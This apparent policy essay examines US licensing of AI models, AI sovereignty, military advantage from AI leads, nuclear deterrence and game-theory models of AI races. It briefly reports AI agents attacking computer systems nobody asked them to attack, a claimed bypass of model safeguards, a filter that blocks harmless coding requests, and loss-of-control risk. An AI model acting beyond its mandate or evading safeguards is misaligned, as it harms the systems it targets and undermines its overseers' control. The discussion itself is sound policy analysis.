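In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from American AI models by requiring a licence. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber-defence. Three days later Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, including those living in the United States, access to either model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

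Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had approved Mythos for a group of American organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still working with officials on access for foreign partners. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

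The order was not tied to any demand on other countries, so it was not coercion in Hirschman's sense. It is also weak evidence of how much a cut-off would hurt. The models had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to rely on them, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would keep working. The company later found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the software flaws that had alarmed officials.

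The order showed that the United States has the legal means to cut off access to American AI and will use them against allies with almost no warning. SiliconANGLE reported that French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral, a Paris-based AI developer.

A government could also use its country's AI companies to watch foreigners. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. American law let the government demand foreigners' records from technology companies under the PRISM surveillance programme, and similar powers would presumably cover what a foreign official types into an American model.

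### How soon a country could switch

| What a supplier withdraws | What happens at first | What a country could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | Services that rely on it stop the same day | A competitor's model or an open-weight one |
| Cloud services | Data and ordinary software may become unreachable, as well as AI | Other data centres, after a slow and costly move |
| Updates to a downloaded model | The model keeps working but gradually falls behind | Its own improvements or another developer's model |
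| New chips | Existing data centres keep running but cannot easily expand | Older chips or another supplier |

Losing access to cloud services would probably do the most immediate damage, because a government may keep its tax records and hospital systems on them. A domestic data centre doesn't remove the risk if a foreign company runs it. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate key facilities and have to obey American law, according to Just Security.

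Models are easier to replace. A business that has designed its software to work with several models might switch in a day, while a hospital that has to test a new model for safety might need months. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. Such a model is an adequate fallback for translating documents or answering customers' questions.

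An open-weight model is a poorer fallback for cyber-defence, because it has to cope with whatever attackers are using. It also needs computers to run on, and a country that has always rented them abroad may have too few. Access to future versions is uncertain too, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that one of them, Kimi K2.6, briefly topped the open-weight rankings in April 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new models, a country that relied on them would still have its old copies, but it would fall further behind each month, and much faster if AI progress sped up.

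### The permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects the gap to widen. He argues that people in the 193 countries without a frontier AI developer have more to fear from AI than Americans do. If AI takes Americans' jobs, they can vote for a government that taxes the companies responsible, whereas Portuguese or Kenyan voters have no such power over a company in San Francisco.

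Leicht sees several reasons for American companies and officials to give Americans access first. Foreign developers can train their own models on the answers of the best models, criminals can misuse the best models, and computing capacity may be too limited to serve everyone. When Anthropic offered a Mythos model to a small group of partners in April 2026, its initial list included no foreign companies or governments. Leicht reckons this gave a few American firms a two-month head start. He thinks such delays in foreign access will matter more as models get better at research and corporate espionage.

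A country without the best AI would still suffer from other people's use of it. Foreign hackers could attack its banks, and foreign companies could undercut its exporters. Leicht expects such countries to keep getting richer and to live well by today's standards. But they would be at the mercy of the countries leading in AI, with little to offer them and no way to resist them.

His conclusion depends heavily on his premises. He assumes, explicitly for the sake of argument, that AI will keep improving at least as fast as it is now, that American developers will take most of the gains, and that power will go to whoever uses the best AI. Accepting these premises means accepting most of the race argument, so the essay is more useful as a description of dependence in such a world than as evidence that we are heading for it.

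Leicht nevertheless advises these countries against trying to build everything themselves. If a government makes its companies use inferior domestic AI, their products get worse or more expensive. It then has to protect those companies from foreign competition, then their customers as well, until much of the economy is protected. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, and Leicht doubts that ageing European countries could do the same.

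He wants countries that depend on foreign AI to make themselves harder to cut off. A country could offer land, electricity and money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. It could also strengthen its position as a supplier of something AI developers need, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, South Korea's memory chips or Germany's skill in manufacturing. These ideas use Hirschman's logic in the customer's favour, because the supplier would lose more by cutting the customer off.

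China has shown that dependence can also be used to put pressure on the United States. In April and October 2025 it tightened its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. According to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*, China required licences even for foreign-made products with traces of Chinese material. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell sees the trade deal with China that Washington announced in June 2025 as a sign that the United States now faces the kind of pressure it has long put on others.

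Few countries have leverage comparable to China's rare earths, and data centres may protect their hosts less than Leicht hopes. He thinks the United States would hesitate to lose computing capacity that its companies had already paid for. But the United States left the June order in place for more than two weeks even though American customers had lost access too. Competition among suppliers probably offers better protection to a country that controls no bottleneck, because an American cut-off would send customers to Chinese models, which Sacks and Lutnick both want to avoid.

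Allies might also stop cooperating. Farrell and Newman think America's power over networks is most at risk if its European allies decide it is abusing that power, because those allies control some of the hubs and could build others. But building new hubs would take years, and a government facing a cut-off next week needs a substitute that already exists.

### Who writes the rules

The opening of *America's AI Action Plan* also promises that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. A company's own rules are the simplest example of how this would work. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic worked with the US government on a new filter for Fable. The filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and it applies to users in Paris and Nairobi as well as in Chicago. Those users had no say in it, although they can choose another model.

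Market share can also help spread technical standards. If thousands of programmers write software for one company's models, its competitors have a reason to make their models work the same way. But a standard need not come from a dominant company or country. For example, a group of banks founded SWIFT and developed common standards for their own transactions.

The evidence is weakest for laws and international rules, although the United States did shape the early internet. In the 1990s the Clinton administration promoted self-regulation around the world. It blocked a plan by the computer scientist Jon Postel for a global body to oversee the internet, and threatened him with prosecution. It gave control of website names to ICANN, a Californian non-profit, under a contract that left the US government with an implicit veto until 2016.

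This influence came largely from legal control over a particular hub, and it came before companies such as Google and Facebook dominated the internet. American rules helped those companies gain their market share. Farrell and Newman partly credit American policy for the companies' success, including a 1996 law that protected websites from being sued over what their users posted.

The European Union has had great influence over privacy rules without leading the internet industry, because foreign companies want its customers and its regulators can enforce its laws. China went further and kept out many American internet companies, so their popularity elsewhere gave Washington little say over China's internet. These cases suggest that a government with a large market and capable regulators can write rules for AI it did not build. But a few cases cannot settle whether market share leads to influence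 over rules, and Farrell and Newman were not testing that question. Small countries may have to accept a supplier's terms if they cannot find another supplier.

### Insuring against a cut-off

Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) links governments' interest in "AI sovereignty" to their growing dependence on a few companies and countries. The term usually means enough control over the AI a country relies on that no foreign government can switch it off. France's defence ministry has hired Mistral to build AI that keeps military intelligence on French servers, and South Korea has HyperCLOVA X, a model trained on Korean language and culture. These systems don't have to be the best in the world to keep working during a dispute with Washington.

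The earlier example gives a rough idea of what such protection is worth. A cut-off costs the country 120 without a fallback and 32 with one. If the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, the fallback reduces the expected loss from 6 a year to 1.6. On that basis the country should pay up to 4.4 a year for it, which is less than 4 per cent of the 120 a year it gets from foreign AI. The fallback is worth somewhat more than this, because a supplier has less reason to threaten a customer who can switch.

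For that money, a country could keep copies of several open-weight models, test them regularly on its most important services, and own enough computers to run them. It could stockpile chips and spare parts, keep backups of government data outside the foreign cloud, and sign contracts with a second supplier. Its companies could still buy the best American models, so the country would avoid the protectionist trap Leicht describes. Allies could share some of the cost, although they would then depend on one another.

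None of this requires a country to finish first, and doing so would not end its dependence. The United States already has the best models, but it relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Chinese minerals to make the chips that run them. Building a better model sooner would not replace those suppliers, and would probably increase demand for what they sell.

A government that wants leverage over other countries has a better reason to stay ahead, but its power over a customer depends on how much worse the customer's next choice is. An American model that is three months ahead of a free Chinese one gives Washington little hold over a foreign tax office that could switch in a week. Washington would have far more power over the office if an American company ran the data centre that held its records, even if that company's AI were second-rate.

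## What a military lead in AI would be worth

Krugman's reasons for denying that nations compete don't apply to war. A country benefits from a richer neighbour that buys more of its exports and sells it better goods, but it gets no such benefit from a better-armed enemy, because the outcome of a war depends on relative strength. Defeat is also harder to remedy than the loss of a civilian AI supplier, which a tax office, for example, can look to replace.

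A simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War shows the difference. Two armies of 100 tanks each fire at each other, and each side's losses depend on how many tanks the other has left and how good they are. If the tanks are equally good, the armies wipe each other out. If one side's tanks destroy targets 25 per cent faster, that side wins with √(100² − 100²/1.25) = 45 tanks left. If both sides improve by 25 per cent, they still wipe each other out, but sooner. Neither army is safer after the same improvement on both sides, whereas two countries that both raise their productivity by 25 per cent are both richer.

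So a military lead is a relative prize, as the race argument requires. How much it is worth depends on what AI would let the leader do.

### Better weapons, a head start and dominance

The most modest claim is that AI improves existing forces incrementally, for example by helping drones find targets. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects the first users of AI on the battlefield to gain similar advantages, which matter but are not new in military history.

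A bolder claim is that a lead of months gives a temporary edge, above all in hacking. The best evidence is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. *2028* argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The edge fades as others catch up, and Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with the June version of Mythos within months. But an intruder who gets into a power grid during those months may still be there afterwards.

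The largest claim is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage over every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Evidence for the smaller claims doesn't establish this one. For example, Ukraine's drones have destroyed a lot of Russian equipment, but Russia still has its nuclear missiles.

### The case that democracies must lead

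Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's was, and if AI improved explosively, a few months might be enough.

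He worries most about a dictatorship with that kind of power. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts, because they relied on soldiers and police who might turn against them. Robots programmed to obey one person would remove that fear, and the dictator's rule might become permanent. Anthropic makes the same point about repression, which has always needed people to carry it out.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which deters aggression and gives democracies time to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese hackers have gained access to important infrastructure in most countries.

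Anthropic and Aschenbrenner also defend a lead on safety grounds. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months making sure it controls its systems and still be 18 months ahead. A country that is two months ahead would lose its lead by doing the same, so it will be tempted to skip the checks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But he would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He repeated in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,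 Part 2* (2026), that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, shares much of this outlook but reaches a different conclusion. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a country can subdue others but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear them. They want the United States to compete hard by putting AI into its armed forces and making more chips at home, but they oppose a dash for monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage it.

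Several of these people would profit if governments took their advice. Anthropic wants the US government to hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and help American companies sell AI abroad. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's call to slow down looks like a sacrifice by comparison, but he says companies could keep their commercial advantage if the slowdown were coordinated. It would also suit whichever company was ahead when it began.

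A government doesn't need a lead in AI to repress its own people. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang while American AI was ahead, and a government can police its citizens with a year-old model. An American lead would do more to limit what China can do to other countries than what it does at home.

On safety, Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. But the American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three to seven months, depending on the test. If democracies may slow down only by the length of their lead, they can't gain a year unless they first widen it or get China to slow down too, and Amodei wants to try both.

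But each month of delay may shorten the American lead by less than a month. If Chinese developers keep up partly by training on American models' answers, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would also slow them down.

### How fast the leap would have to be

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race to superintelligence, but they also set out what would have to be true for the winner to gain a decisive advantage. First, AI would have to increase military power very rapidly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and those rivals would have to fail to stop the project before it was finished. Second, AI would have to overcome existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons.

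Suppose, using the Gulf War as a guide, that a decisive lead equals 25 years of ordinary military progress. If progress were ten times as fast, roughly the pace Aschenbrenner describes, a country would have to be two and a half years ahead. A three-month lead would be decisive only if progress were 100 times as fast as usual.

Only an intelligence explosion seems likely to produce such speed, and Sytsma's model suggests that the explosion would have to advance AI faster than competitors could copy it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the leader could use its better AI to interfere with its competitors' development.

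Even if AI came up with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, Fearon writes, people would still have to build the factories, organise production and teach soldiers to use the drones. Each step involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Anthropic, by contrast, says a government could deploy a model's new military abilities "in weeks, not years".

Both could be right about different things. Almost as soon as training ends, an army could use a model to find software flaws, but a drone design is useless until somebody makes thousands of the drones. Robots might eventually speed up that production, but building the robots would also take time.

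Hacking is therefore the best candidate for a sudden leap. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's armed forces before anyone had built a new weapon. Fearon allows that if one side could disable the other's communications while protecting its own, its conventional forces would be much more powerful for a time, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides were good at hacking, neither could trust its own equipment, and he thinks that might discourage them from starting a war.

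### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent that of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Now it can destroy foreign cities without first defeating anyone's army, so invading it would be extremely dangerous. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

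Neither an economic lead, however large, nor better tanks would let a country fully impose its will on a rival that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar point about AGI in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, arguing that even a massive lead in it would not be enough.

To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, intercept them after launch, or combine the two. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. The attacker would have to find every submarine, lorry-mounted missile launcher and hidden bomb, and hit them all at nearly the same moment with a system that nobody could test realistically beforehand. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per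 cent, leaving a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives to fire its missiles.

Defence has to be just as close to perfect. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its allies intercepted. That was a remarkable success against ordinary explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same success rate would have meant three nuclear explosions.

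The rival would also respond to the threat, and Fearon lists many ways to do it, most of which don't require advanced AI:

- surrounding real missiles with decoys
- disconnecting launch systems from outside networks
- choosing routes and targets at random, since no AI can predict a coin toss it cannot observe
- moving submarines to inland waters such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships
- smuggling small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

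Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

Someone who believes in decisive advantage can always imagine a cleverer AI that would defeat each of these measures. Fearon calls this Calvinball, after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear deterrence would be the main worry by then.

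Pimpale (2026) gives a more specific reply in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that deterrence has survived because attacking it is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can defeat its rival's defences by building more missiles. By the mid-2030s, AI might let the leading country, but no other, develop and build military hardware for about a tenth of the cost.

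That country could then afford projects that are too expensive today. Satellites with radar and lasers could search for submarines, and underwater drones could follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors could be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders more willing to order a strike.

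The result depends heavily on how far costs fall. In the table, which uses Pimpale's prices, the rival builds 100 more missiles for $100 million. In the last column, the rival also spends $45 million on 900 decoys that the defence cannot tell from real missiles. Each interceptor stops one missile or decoy.

| Price of an interceptor | Cost of stopping 100 missiles | Cost with 900 decoys added |
|---|---|---|
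| $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 million, after a tenfold fall | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $100,000, after a hundredfold fall | $10 million | $100 million |

Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall in costs, which would only bring the two sides level, and cheap decoys would put the rival ahead again. His example of the advantage reversing assumes interceptors at $100,000, which requires a hundredfold fall. At that price the leader would win even against the decoys, spending $100 million to counter an attack that cost the rival $145 million.

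Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research, development and administration make up roughly half of the costs at one and 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would still be between 31 and 51 per cent of what they were. A tenfold fall would also require much lower prices for parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

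Pimpale's other argument, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is about speed. He accepts that a country can build tunnels and decoys for its mobile launchers fairly quickly, but he expects a leader with better AI to find ways around them faster. This is a better reply to Fearon than the argument about cost, because countermeasures don't help a country whose rival keeps overcoming them. Even so, Pimpale expects satellites to find only "most" of the launchers, and interceptors in orbit would not stop a bomb in a shipping container.

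Fearon's argument seems stronger, at least for the next decade and for countries with large, well-hidden arsenals. The attacker has to succeed against every weapon, because its rival needs only a few to get through. Small arsenals are more vulnerable. Even a false belief that deterrence is about to fail could be dangerous, as Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn in other chapters of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

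Nuclear weapons protect distant territories less well, because a country is much less likely to risk its cities for them than for its own survival. A lead in AI might therefore still decide a limited war, such as one over Taiwan. Fearon worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. But he thinks AI will probably help defenders more on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors can find them. A realistic military prize is therefore closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance than to a monopoly of power, though it would matter greatly to the people of Taiwan.

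### Whether rivals could stop the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that no great power would stand by while a rival finished building a superintelligence. A threatened state might begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt the training of their models. If that failed, it could hack the data centres' cooling and power systems or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and saboteurs could still reach them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these threats to hold everyone back, and call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

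Others doubt that the threat would work. A researcher at RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. A rival might also fail to notice a breakthrough in time. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes a comparison with the first Soviet nuclear test, which British and American aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles from the air. A breakthrough in AI releases no such particles, and DeepSeek's progress took many Americans by surprise. Pimpale adds that sabotage would help only before the leader had trained AI good enough to keep its advantage.

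Sabotage that worked against an American project would presumably also work against a Chinese one. The United States could then fall behind for a while without being defeated, because it could delay the leader. Losing the race would therefore be fatal only if sabotage failed, or was at least too dangerous to try.

The three conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. An intelligence explosion would help to meet all three, because the leader could improve its weapons, search for submarines and defend its data centres faster than anyone could react. Without one, each condition looks difficult to meet.

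### From a commercial model to an army

The Chinese army buys AI from commercial developers. Anthropic reports that the army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the army has also brought DeepSeek into its health service, and that the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in February. The Pentagon buys from AI companies too, including Scale AI.

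This is good evidence that governments want commercial AI, but it doesn't show how well the technology works in battle. Managing hospital records is very different from directing drones under fire. The more alarming examples also come from Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek was chosen even though its models haven't generally been the best in the world. An army needs AI that it can run on its own computers and adapt to its own equipment, and it may prefer a slightly older model that allows this to a better one that doesn't. Open-weight models suit these needs well. If China's army can download a model that is three months behind the American leaders, a three-month commercial lead gives the American army little advantage in tasks the older model can already do.

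A lead in the number of chips may matter more than a lead in the quality of models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many AI systems a country can run as well as on how good they are. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the American and Chinese armies had equally good models, the American army could, in principle, run many more copies. But an army needs far less computing power than hundreds of millions of consumers do, and in a war the Chinese government could take chips from civilian users.

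A lead in models adds most directly to military power in hacking, where software is most of the weapon. Even there, it can strengthen defence as well as attack. The company that first builds a model like Mythos can let friendly governments and software makers use it to repair their systems, as the Firefox developers did, before others have a similar model. A lead of a few months is valuable for this if people use the time to install the repairs.

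For most other weapons, the AI model is a small part of what is needed. Bauschard lists what AI-driven drones require besides software, including minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them. He thinks the United States needs AI good enough to counter what China has, but he objects to measuring national power by ranking models. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China had better robots and used AI in more of its factories. He is concerned with specific differences in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other cannot detect or recover from.

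Anthropic's own scenarios support this objection. The company calls model intelligence the most important part of the contest. But in its more pessimistic scenario for 2028, the balance of power shifts towards China even though American models are still slightly better, because China puts AI to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Fearon similarly thinks the largest military gains may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that a country's ability to do this probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

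## Whether a real prize justifies racing

A military lead in AI is valuable because the rival doesn't have it. Whether racing for that lead makes sense also depends on the downsides of the race itself, though many people conclude from the lead's value alone that each country must race.

### One prize, four games

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build advanced AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains an edge. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by racing (5 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the aircraft subsidies.

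Racing could also create a danger for everyone, such as an AI that escapes its developers' control. A shared loss of 2 could represent a 2 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 100. The table adds this danger and shows what one country gets under different assumptions about it.

| Cost to each country | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
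|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| 2 from any race | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| 2 from one racer, 5 from two | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Hold back |
| 0 from one racer, 5 from two | 4 | 5 | 0 | −3 | Do the opposite of the rival |

In every row, a country that races alone finishes 5 ahead of its rival, but racing is the best choice, whatever the rival does, only when there is no shared danger.

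When any race lowers each side's payoff by 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because 0 is better than −2. But if the loss rises to 5 when both race, holding back is best even against a rival that races.

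The bottom row resembles the contest in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to back out loses. Each side wants to look unstoppable so that the other gives way.

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that global AI competition is closest to a stag hunt, partly because one country can use a model without leaving less of it for others. This reason is persuasive for commercial AI but not for military advantage, which two countries can't both have over each other.

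*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety becomes less secure if its rival carries on, so both reduce safety to the minimum. This follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control as a future one. A large enough shared harm would change the result, as it does in the table.

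Whether racing is justified also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If a Chinese project would be just as dangerous whether or not the United States raced, American restraint would not make anyone safer. But if two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one, because each cuts corners to beat the other, one side's restraint helps even if the other keeps racing.

### How much trust restraint needs

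In the stag hunt, let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 4p − 2(1 − p) and racing has an expected payoff of 3p, so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. If the shared harm from any race is 5 instead of 2, that threshold falls to one-third.

Katzke and Futerman use a more hopeful example. Each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those numbers, a country does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 per cent. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement worthwhile.

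The worse it is to hold back alone, the surer a country must be that its rival will hold back too. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of −2 in the stag hunt above, the country has to be 91 per cent sure. People who believe that superintelligence would leave the loser at the winner's mercy will put the payoff at −10 or lower. A decisive prize therefore makes both racing and trusting a rival more dangerous.

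### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up racing even if both would rather not. Suppose China will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the United States will do the same. It is 80 per cent confident, so it holds back. An American president then promises to keep racing, mainly to reassure voters. China's confidence falls to 50 per cent, and it begins to race. Americans see the new Chinese data centres as evidence that they were right to worry.

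This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. A government can't easily show that its intentions for AI are defensive, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two companies that choose how fast to develop AI at each moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily. Whether they race can depend on what each expects the other to do. If the companies are equally advanced and their AI is not too far ahead of safety research, both may pause. But if each expects the other to race, both race at full speed, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.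 So faster safety research is not enough to end a race, and a pause is easier to agree on before AI gets far ahead of safety research. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China.

The danger may also build up too slowly for anyone to notice. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), careless development scores more points than careful development in every round, but it adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always careless can expect 68 if nothing goes wrong. The careful pair does better on average once the risk of losing everything exceeds 13 per cent. In the experiment, falling behind led players to take more risks.

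### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's level of safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

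Enmity, written e, measures how much a team cares about winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, a team with safety s that cuts it by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But among n equal teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added a risk of x for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

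s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster in other cases with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
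|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity, more teams and, less obviously, more information all raise the risk. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, and researchers now publish the gap between American and Chinese models month by month.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has no way for teams to negotiate or stay out of the race, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. The risks are lower when skill matters more than cutting corners. At µ = 2, for example, two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's capability take full precautions. The model's main lesson for the race argument is that the more each side has to lose from the other's success, the more risk both will take.

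In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. They assume, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find that racing is most tempting when the states are almost level. When one is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up.

A rough calculation shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to make sense. Suppose two equal states value winning safely at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone, with a 15% chance of catastrophe and certain victory otherwise, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. The pause is better when C is above about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. Human extinction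 would easily be that bad. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but expect more as governments take the danger more seriously.

### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions make a race disastrous because it risks war, loss of control and the concentration of power.

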